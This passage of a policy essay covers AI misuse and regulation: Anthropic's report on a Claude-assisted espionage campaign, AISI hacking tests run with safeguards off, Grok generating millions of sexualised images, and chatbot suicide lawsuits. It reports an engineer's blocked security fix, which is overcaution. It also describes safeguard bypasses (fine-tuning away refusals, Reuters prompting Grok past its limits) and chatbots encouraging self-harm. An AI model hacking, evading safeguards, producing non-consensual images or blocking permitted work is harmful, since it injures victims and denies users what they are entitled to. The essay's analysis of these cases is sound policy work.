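People still try to misuse hosted models despite these controls. Anthropic studied 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations. In its September 2026 report, covered by CyberScoop, Anthropic describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and argues that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

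The misuse in that report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the only case involving Fable or Mythos-class models was one of distillation. This is mildly encouraging, since those are Anthropic's most capable and most closely guarded models. But the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, Fable 5 was available for only about nine weeks of that period, and Anthropic could only report misuse that it noticed.

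### More capability for vetted customers

Strict screening also blocks defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in. Providers have responded by letting vetted customers do more. In 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including defenders in the Project Glasswing programme, who could use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI has a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives this version only to approved security users, through its Daybreak programme, and still monitors them.

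Limited release gives defenders a head start. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small company network, in 3 out of 10 attempts. In July AISI reported that leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The Decoder explains that AISI sees this gap as time for defenders to use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become freely available. But defenders who spend those months applying for access will get little benefit from them.

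Some defenders are unhappy with the arrangement. In the ./techtipsy blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own project. Claude found one that needed only a one-line fix, but after the engineer agreed to the fix, the safeguards stopped Claude. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to hand over identification, give up any special limits on how long Anthropic kept the data, and wait several business days for an answer that might be no. Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group in *The safety penalty*, similarly argues that restrictive models hold up teams responding to an attack.

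These complaints are fair, but Claude had no way to know that the engineer owned the project. Providers could sometimes check ownership without asking for a passport. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already ask applicants to prove that they control the site, for example by putting a particular file on it. A model could do more for a customer who had passed such a check, though only on that customer's own systems. The check would work better for a live website than for a folder of source code, which an attacker might have stolen.

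### A test with the safeguards off

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a much harder test than the one Mythos Preview had passed. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

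AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the test doesn't show whether an ordinary customer could do this through an OpenAI account. With the safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra might have succeeded 12 times or not at all. To find out, AISI would need to have skilled people try to get past the safeguards. There is reason to worry that they would succeed, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat the safeguards of even the best-defended systems.

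The test also leaves some doubt about what the models could do to a real company. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders. A setup mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. But the lack of internet access and the small network, which offered fewer ways in, made the test harder. AISI describes the results as a lower bound.

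The test is most informative about people who face no safeguards, such as someone who steals the weights or later downloads an open model of similar ability. It also shows how much depends on OpenAI's safeguards, because $168 per network is too little to deter attackers.

### Who can prevent misuse most cheaply

Stout thinks governments should rely on the companies that provide access to models. He borrows the idea of the "least-cost avoider" from the economics of law, which holds that when several people could prevent a harm, the duty should fall on whoever can do so at the lowest cost. For example, a landlord can repair a broken stair more easily than every visitor can learn to step over it.

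Stout's advice is to "Police the API, Not the Model". He argues that the provider is often best placed to prevent distillation and other misuse of a hosted model, because it can see suspicious patterns long before a regulator could. It can also improve its defences after each incident without waiting for Congress. He thinks courts are more likely to uphold restrictions on services and transactions than a ban on a free model file.

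The espionage campaign supports this argument fairly well, since one company discovered attacks on about 30 others by examining its own records. But the victims might also have been able to prevent the harm at little expense. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's view that ordinary good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. Good practice also protects an organisation against attackers who use other models or no AI at all. However, policing the leading AI providers still makes sense, because there are only a few of them and millions of organisations to persuade.

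The most serious objection is that attackers can leave providers that police misuse. The NCSC says that attacks have become cheaper largely because hacking software is widely available and works with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Stout himself wants open models to stay available, because people won't pay $200 a month for AI to protect each of the billions of devices that need it. That is a reasonable argument, but the better providers police their APIs, the more of the remaining misuse will involve models that aren't accessed through an API.

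Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. To connect 50 harmless-looking requests, a provider has to store them for a while, along with everyone else's. Providers can limit the intrusion by having software do most of the reading and by deleting ordinary conversations after a fixed time. But an attacker could then work slowly enough that the early requests are deleted before the later ones arrive, so no retention period gives both full privacy and full protection.

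Another problem is that private companies decide who may use a powerful tool. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for different levels of access, but it complains that each company sets its own levels, without shared criteria or a clear way to appeal. It says some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have received. Anthropic has reversed thousands of bans on appeal, which shows that it makes mistakes, and it judges those appeals itself. A regulator could leave daily decisions to providers but require them to publish their criteria and let an outside body review refusals.

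### The same campaign on downloaded weights

If the spies had downloaded an open-weight model in September 2025 instead of using Claude, they could have kept much of their system, since most of their other tools were already open source. But the model would have been weaker. According to AISI, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones at hacking through most of 2025. The spies would have had roughly the abilities of a closed model from between November 2024 and March 2025, and their operators would probably have had to do much more themselves. They chose a model that an American company was watching, which suggests that they thought the difference was worth the risk.

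By June 2026 the spies would no longer have faced that choice. AISI estimates that GLM-5.2, released that month, is level with closed models from about November 2025 to February 2026, which came out after the campaign. A group repeating the campaign could therefore download a model at least about as good at hacking as the one the spies used.

The group could fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and then wouldn't need a cover story. Nobody would compare the group's requests, and it would have no account to lose. Most importantly, nobody could warn all 30 organisations. Each would have to notice its own intruder, and investigators would have to connect the cases afterwards from whatever traces the attackers left.

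Some of those traces would be easy to find. The NCSC says the programs attackers currently use to run AI hacking agents are noisy, although it warns that later ones may be stealthier. The group would also need machines that could run a large model at several operations a second. A government has its own data centres, but a criminal gang would probably rent machines from a company that would at least know who was paying.

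### Duties to know customers and report misuse

Anthropic seems to have warned the victims voluntarily. US law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but it imposes no comparable general duty to report a customer who is breaking into a government agency. California requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", usually within 15 days. The law defines these mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage, so a handful of espionage break-ins probably wouldn't count.

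Requiring providers to warn known victims would be an easy improvement. The duty would apply only after a provider had found a serious attack, so the provider wouldn't have to identify or monitor anyone new. A general duty to identify customers would be much more intrusive, and the spies would have been among the people best able to evade it.

The main American proposal for identifying customers came from the Commerce Department in January 2024. It would have required cloud companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department took comments until April 2024 but does not appear to have issued a final rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks came from an earlier order, which Trump had signed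 in January 2021.

The proposal wouldn't have covered the spies' Claude accounts, because it concerned services on which customers can run software of their choice. It would have covered a foreign gang that rented American servers to run a downloaded model. The cloud company might not know what the gang was doing, but investigators who traced an attack to those servers would have a name to start with.

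## Grok's sexualised images and the chatbot lawsuits: rules aimed at outputs

Two groups of cases tested output regulation in 2026. In the first, people on the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make millions of sexualised pictures, many of real women who had not consented. In the second, bereaved families and state governments sued companies over what their chatbots had written to vulnerable people. The providers kept the model weights in both, so export controls and safeguards against theft would have made no difference.

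xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made Grok and owned X. One group therefore built the model, ran it for customers and operated the site where the pictures appeared. Most of the laws that regulators tried to use covered only one of these activities.

### Counting the pictures

Grok has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter a photo. In late December 2025, users began sending it photos of other people, often women and sometimes children, and asking it to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly. Requests surged on December 31, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

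The three New York Times reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify images containing women and the other to identify sexual images. After checking a selection by hand, they estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images and classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH estimated from this that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days were sexualised. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. That estimate is fairly rough because it is based on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of about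 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH's total is probably higher because it included men and children, covered two more days and counted anyone in swimwear or underwear. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, got similar figures to CCDH, whose numbers a sceptic might discount because Musk sued the group in 2023. For *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images and found that 53% contained people in minimal clothing. About 81% of those people appeared to be women.

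None of these researchers could tell from a picture whether the person in it had consented to it. Some users presumably wanted pictures of themselves or of imaginary people, so the totals count sexualised images, whether or not they were unlawful. The totals also leave out images made privately in Grok's separate app. Indicator's *Briefing* reports that, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, users of the app had made sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

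### What X changed

On January 8, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. A week later it announced that the account would no longer put real people in revealing clothes for any user in any country. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, X also said Grok would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, but only where such images are illegal.

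Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website. Reuters got Grok to make sexualised images of people after telling it that those people had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X was slow to remove pictures already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on January 15. People could still open some of the others through their direct URLs after X removed the posts.

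X blamed its users, and a spokesperson quoted in TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* said the company would punish people who asked Grok for illegal pictures just as it punishes people who post them. Someone who asks for a picture of a colleague undressed has done something wrong, but Grok generated the picture and posted it from its own account. X reduced the number of these pictures by changing one service, which was much easier than finding and punishing a very large number of users.

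X and xAI could also have prevented much of it. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and an estimate that Grok had 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

### Which laws applied, and to whom

| Law | Maker or operator of the AI tool | Platform that spreads the picture | Person who asks for it |
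|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | No duty to prevent creation | Must remove a reported picture within 48 hours | Commits a crime by publishing it |
| UK Online Safety Act | Covers some chatbots only | Must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content | Not covered |
| UK creation offence, from February 6, 2026 | Not its main target | Not its main target | Commits a crime by making or requesting it |
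| EU Digital Services Act | Covered only if it also runs a regulated service | Must assess and reduce the risk, if very large | Not covered |
| EU AI Act ban, from December 2, 2026 | May not supply the tool without reasonable safety measures | Not covered as a platform | Covered only if acting professionally |
| Minnesota law, from August 1, 2026 | Faces fines of $500,000 | Covered only if it offers the tool | Not its main target |

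The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of a real person without consent. It covers AI forgeries if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish them from real photographs. But it mainly concerns nudity and sexual acts, so most bikini pictures fall outside it. It's also unclear who published Grok's pictures, because the user asked for them and Grok's account posted them. A prosecutor could argue that the user published a picture through Grok. The case against xAI would be harder, because the crime requires knowledge and nobody at the company looked at each picture before it was posted.

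The act's requirement that platforms remove reported images took effect on May 19, 2026, four months after the surge in Grok's images in January. A victim has to find the image and report it, and the platform then has 48 hours to remove it. At its January rate, Grok would post almost a million more images in that time.

Minnesota went further and made the tool's operator responsible. It banned apps and websites that let users generate sexualised images of people without their consent, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. xAI sued to stop the law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), which is critical of both Musk and these apps, argued that the legislature had not drafted the law narrowly enough. The judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was so urgent. On September 4 he refused to block the law while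 the case continues, even though the Justice Department had supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). That decision does not settle whether the law is constitutional, so xAI may still win.

Some of the women in the pictures have also sued. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California let their proposed class action proceed there over xAI's objections.

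#### Britain

Ofcom, the media regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act lets it regulate services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the act. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by Grok's separate app. The law firm Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that AI content shared by users counts as user-generated content, so the act would apply if somebody posted one of those images on X.

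This result is strange, since the same company's model made both pictures. It follows from an act that Parliament wrote for social media, where the danger comes from what users show each other, while a private chat with a model has only one user.

Britain partly filled the gap by making it a crime, from February 6, to create an intimate image of someone without consent or to ask for one. The request alone is an offence, so it doesn't matter who published the picture. But the police would have to learn about requests made in private, and xAI's records might be the only evidence.

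Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open as of its October 14 update. Ofcom had found that some accounts could access pornography on X without proof of age, and X had fixed this. Ofcom then set aside its questions about children's access to concentrate on illegal content. It had made no findings about Grok. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the site.

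#### The European Union

On January 26 the European Commission opened its own case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to look for risks in their services and reduce them. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) lists the duties in question, including a duty to send the Commission a special risk report before adding a feature that could seriously change the platform's risks. This is the most promising rule in the episode, because X would have had to consider the risk of Grok generating images of undressed women before it produced any.

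Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough connected to it. X could respond that another company runs Grok, though that defence looks weak when Grok answers users in their replies. Self-assessment is of little use if a platform can leave out its riskiest feature.

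The Commission had not decided the case by December 3 and may take much longer. It opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still reply before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Vergnolle adds that American officials are pressing Europe to enforce the act less.

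Meanwhile the EU amended its AI Act to ban the tools themselves. The ban applies to companies that sell an AI system for making such images, companies that sell any AI system that lacks reasonable measures to prevent them, and deployers who use a system to make them (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*). The Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The safety measures could include detecting abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

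Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed another law when it had not enforced the DSA. Her complaint is fair for X, but the DSA's risk duties apply only to very large services, and many undressing sites are small and offer nothing else. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a photo of an imaginary person, and none refused it because of its content.

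At least two of those sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. Sites can run an open-weight model without an Alibaba account, so Alibaba can't cut them off by closing one. The ban still applies to the sites because it covers what the tool does, regardless of where its weights came from.

The European Commission is also pressing the companies that lead people to these tools. Its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* describes requests for information that it sent to the Apple and Google app stores, Google Search and Meta. This seems sensible because there are far fewer app stores than undressing apps.

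#### Elsewhere

The quickest response was to block Grok. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block it. Both lifted their blocks within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. They got an answer from the company far sooner than Ofcom or the Commission did, but the blocks cut off everyone, including people using Grok for homework.

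### Why a chatbot is not a phone company

X's statement treats Grok rather like a telephone, with the caller responsible for the call. American law has a category for businesses that actually work this way. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as sending information the user chooses between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". A company that sells this service to the public is a common carrier, which must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request and generally isn't responsible for what its customers say.

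The act classifies businesses that generate, store or transform information as information services and exempts them from the duties of a carrier. Regulators and judges argued for about two decades over how to classify internet access, until a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that it is an information service. Grok is much easier to classify, because it generates a new picture when a user sends it a photograph and eight words.

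Treating a model provider as a common carrier would also make safety harder. Common carriers must serve everyone, whereas the complaint about Grok was that it refused too few requests. If Linnet's developer were a common carrier, it might break the law by cutting off a customer who kept asking how to make nerve gas.

The argument for borrowing one part of the old carrier rules, outside review of refusals, is stronger. If a few companies control the best models, they can shut a business out of a tool it depends on. Review would give customers some of the protection they have against a carrier, without requiring providers to answer every question.

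The same problem arises with Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act. If someone posts a libel on a message board, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but generally not the board. The law protects the host only for information that somebody else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as a provider of it.

Courts have had to decide how much a website can contribute to illegal content before it loses its legal protection. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit considered Roommates.com, which made people looking for a flat state their sex and sexual orientation. The site lost its protection for those questions because it had written them, but kept it for a box where users could write whatever they liked. The court's test was whether the website had materially contributed to what made the content illegal.

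Under that test, Section 230 would probably not protect X from lawsuits over Grok's pictures. If a user gives Grok a lawful photograph of a woman at a wedding and asks for a nude version, Grok supplies the nudity, which is the illegal part. If the user had made the same picture with another company's app and uploaded it to X, Section 230 would probably protect X from the woman's lawsuit.

Providers can answer that a model is a neutral tool, like a word processor, and that the user is the real author. This argument is convincing when a user dictates a paragraph and asks for the spelling to be fixed, but weak when the user types one line and the model writes the rest. The difficult cases lie in between, such as a chatbot that repeats a false accusation from a website. The chatbot resembles a search engine if it copies the sentence with a link, but it looks like an author if it blends several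 pages into an accusation that none of them contained.

European law has similar categories. The DSA shields companies that merely transmit or store what their users provide, and a chatbot's answers don't fit that description well. The Commission has still brought ChatGPT under the act's extra rules for very large services, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. Officials can evidently apply an old category to a chatbot if they are willing to interpret it broadly.

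#### Resellers

Some AI companies do behave like carriers. A reseller may buy access to Claude in bulk, forward its customers' requests and return the replies unchanged. It doesn't write the replies, and often it couldn't judge them. Running its own filters would mostly duplicate work that Anthropic already does.

Phone companies have a comparable problem with fraudulent automated calls, which often pass through several small carriers. American rules require a carrier to help investigators trace a suspicious call back along the chain within 24 hours, and to refuse traffic from companies that have not registered their plans for preventing such calls, but not to listen to the calls themselves.

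A similar rule would suit AI resellers. Each would record which customer sent a request, attach that customer's code to it and promptly answer the provider's questions about it. The provider could then see that 50 harmless-looking requests came from one person through an account shared by thousands. Complying would cost honest resellers something. Dishonest resellers would ignore the rule, but providers could refuse their traffic, as phone companies do.

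The comparison fails once the reseller adds something of its own. A reseller that instructs the model to play a flirtatious character, for example, has helped write the answer. The Chinese court in the AlienChat case took much the same view when it convicted the app's developers rather than the maker of the model.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She argued that Character Technologies had designed the characters to seem like real people and failed to protect children from them.

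Her case depended partly on whether the app was a product. Under American law, the maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it was careful. A service provider is normally liable only if it was careless, and a publisher is rarely liable for bad information.

In 1991, the Ninth Circuit considered a case in which two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. It held that the publisher was not liable. The court reasoned that the book as a physical object was a product, but the ideas in it were not. It distinguished the book from an aeronautical chart, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too.

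A chatbot expresses ideas, like an encyclopedia, but it is also a tool, like a compass. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dealt with this by letting Garcia's product claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. Character Technologies had not relied on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss.

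Conway's division works well for age checks but is harder to apply when a character tells a lonely boy it loves him. Those words express an idea, but the company trained the model to talk that way and presumably benefited when users stayed longer. A court could ask whether the company could have used a safer design that didn't ban any particular idea. Interrupting a conversation about suicide to offer a crisis line would qualify, but forbidding the characters to be sad probably wouldn't.

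The company's other main defence was free speech. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' right to receive speech, but at that early stage she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model.)

Whether chatbot output is protected speech is a harder question than whether Daniel Bernstein's encryption program was. Bernstein wrote Snuffle to express an idea to other cryptographers, whereas nobody at Character Technologies had written or even read the messages to Setzer. Still, it would be alarming if chatbot output had no protection. A state could then forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, which would harm the millions of people who use them to read about politics. The users' right to receive information seems the best basis for protecting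 output. That right wouldn't have to block a claim like Garcia's, because courts already allow some lawsuits over harmful words, such as a doctor's negligent advice.

Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, and no higher court ever reviewed Conway's ruling. A trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other judges, although lawyers in later cases can cite it.

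### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not ("Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI," Tech Policy Press, October 2026). According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

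The states have an advantage over Garcia because they are complaining about what OpenAI said. A company's advertising is plainly its own speech, and the First Amendment doesn't protect false advertising, so a court could decide that part of the case without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its answers are speech. But a company can satisfy a rule against false advertising by promising less, and an honest warning might end the deception without making the chatbot safer.

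These suits also benefit from the records a hosted service keeps. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in 2025 after he died by suicide at 16. They allege that the company's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that is right, it is strong evidence that OpenAI could have noticed he was at risk, though a flag on a message is much less than a diagnosis, and OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Without the conversations, the family might never have known what ChatGPT told him.

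### Europe's new product liability law

The EU has answered one of the questions in *Garcia* by statute, since its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive covers software whether the customer installs it on a laptop or uses it through the cloud, so Linnet's developer could be liable for a defect whether it sold the weights or an API account. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

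An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. An ordinary family would have almost no chance of proving a defect in a model with a trillion weights. The directive therefore lets a court order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely.

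The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Humiliation and loss of privacy are not enough by themselves. A woman whose photo Grok altered to show her undressed could claim compensation under the directive if she developed a diagnosed illness as a result, but otherwise she would have to rely on another law.

It also keeps something like the mushroom rule, because its introduction says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product, even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours. The columnist had meant minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction.

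If a chatbot had given the same advice, its provider would probably have more trouble escaping liability than the publisher, because it sells software meant to produce safe and useful answers and can test and correct that software. But the provider could cite the horseradish case, especially if the chatbot had only repeated a web page, and courts will have to decide the question.

Open models are exempt if the developer supplies them as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. A university that published Linnet's weights would probably qualify. Moonshot, which gives away Kimi K3's weights but also sells access to the model, would find it harder to qualify. A company that builds a free model into a paid app is responsible for the whole app, including defects in the model. So an injured person can often sue someone even after an open release, as long as the user got the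 model through a business.

### The limits of waiting for an output

Rules on outputs have the advantage of targeting the harm people suffer, and they don't depend on a training-compute threshold that goes out of date. An undressing site breaks the EU ban whether it runs a downloaded model or its own. A control on weights could have stopped a site using a downloaded model only by keeping a general image model, with many harmless uses, away from everyone.

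Most of the harm from Grok's pictures happened in about two weeks, and eleven months later neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision. Fair procedures take time, and a company should be able to answer the evidence against it, but regulators could get faster temporary powers. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) wrote for Ofcom that the existing process for blocking a site depends on the courts and is not especially quick. He suggested a power to order a company to act in urgent cases while an investigation continues. Such a power would have suited the Grok case well, since X needed only to switch off one feature.

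Enforcement also requires someone who can be held responsible. Griffiths noted that Ofcom finds it particularly hard to collect fines from overseas sites with no assets in Britain. Software that acts by itself complicates enforcement further. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit indicated that under the federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing". According to a post on Techdirt's *negligence* page, the challenge is to work out which person that is.

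Someone can use a downloaded model on a home computer to make an intimate picture of a neighbour and never post it. Britain's offence of creating such images forbids this, but the neighbour doesn't know to complain and no company has a log. The police might find the picture only if they seized the computer for another reason. The law may still deter some people, and it gives victims a remedy if the picture gets out.

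Penalties work worst when a single answer could do enormous damage. Suppose Linnet has a one in 10,000 chance each year of giving somebody the missing step for a biological weapon, and the attack would cost a trillion dollars. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But if the developer is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that in court, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year. A company that considered nothing else would spend no more than that on prevention. Raising the fine wouldn't help, because the company couldn't pay it. Compulsory insurance would help a little, since an insurer would want to inspect Linnet before covering it, but no insurer could pay a trillion dollars either.

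## The European Union's rules on models and China's rules on services

A fine imposed after a disaster does little to prevent it, so lawmakers in the European Union and China also give developers duties in advance. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, regardless of how developers supply them, while China's main rules, from 2023, regulate the services that companies offer to the Chinese public. In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on its largest models, a month before the United States repealed its own control on weights.

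### What Europe counts as a model

The AI Act became law in August 2024. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Linnet is a model, and a tutoring app that runs on it is an AI system.

The Act's rules for a system depend mostly on its use, so software that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" whichever model it runs on. The rules for a general-purpose model depend on how capable it is, and they apply to its provider, which is normally the developer.

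Because "a wide range of tasks" is vague, the European Commission added a computing threshold. It considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. By the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, a model with 8 billion parameters passes the threshold after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens. The threshold is only a guide, because a model that just transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if its training exceeds 10^23 operations.

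The duties apply once a company places the model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, for money or for free. The company can supply it through an API, a download, a physical copy or a chatbot that it runs itself. Linnet's developer therefore has the same legal status whether it sells API accounts in Paris or publishes weights that people in Paris can download. European officials don't have to decide whether an answer from Linnet is an export of Linnet, the question that made the American order against Fable 5 so doubtful.

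The Act also covers developers outside Europe unless they clearly keep their models off the EU market. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that without such an exclusion, the developer keeps the model duties even when another company builds the product. If the developer excludes the EU but another company brings the model there as part of a product, that company takes on the duties. This closes a loophole, but the company may know very little about how the developer trained the model.

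Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties. It must keep technical documents for regulators, give useful information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of what it trained the model on.

### Heavier duties above 10^25 operations

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the repealed American rule. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

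A design choice that users never see can determine which side of this line a model falls on. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only these "active" parameters count in the formula. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion (3.2%) were active. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens, it would reach 10^25 operations with 83 billion active parameters, or about 3% of the total. The power to designate models below the line is therefore important.

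A provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks those tests find. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines that store it against attack. This security duty covers theft of the weights better than the American storage conditions did, because a developer that sells Linnet in Europe must also guard the copy in California.

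Companies can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every such model: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They must also protect the weights from theft by insiders and by outsiders who don't work for a government. They have to consider any other thieves they expect, but the code doesn't clearly require defences that would stop a major intelligence service, the attacker that worries security experts most.

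Signatories don't have to guard a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A strong open release from China may therefore end other developers' duty to guard the weights of weaker models, as with the similar American exemption.

The Act also has a fairly narrow exemption for open-source models. A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documents or the information for other companies, but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, because everyone has to be free to use, change and share the model.

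The exemption doesn't apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. This is the largest difference from the American control on weights, which didn't apply to published models of any size. If Linnet took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, its developer would have to assess the dangers before publishing its weights. The code also requires safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks and other tampering, given how the developer plans to release the model. No known safeguard on published weights reliably does so, as the experiments on removing refusals showed. A signatory that took this requirement seriously would have to show that Linnet was acceptably safe without its refusals, or keep the weights private.

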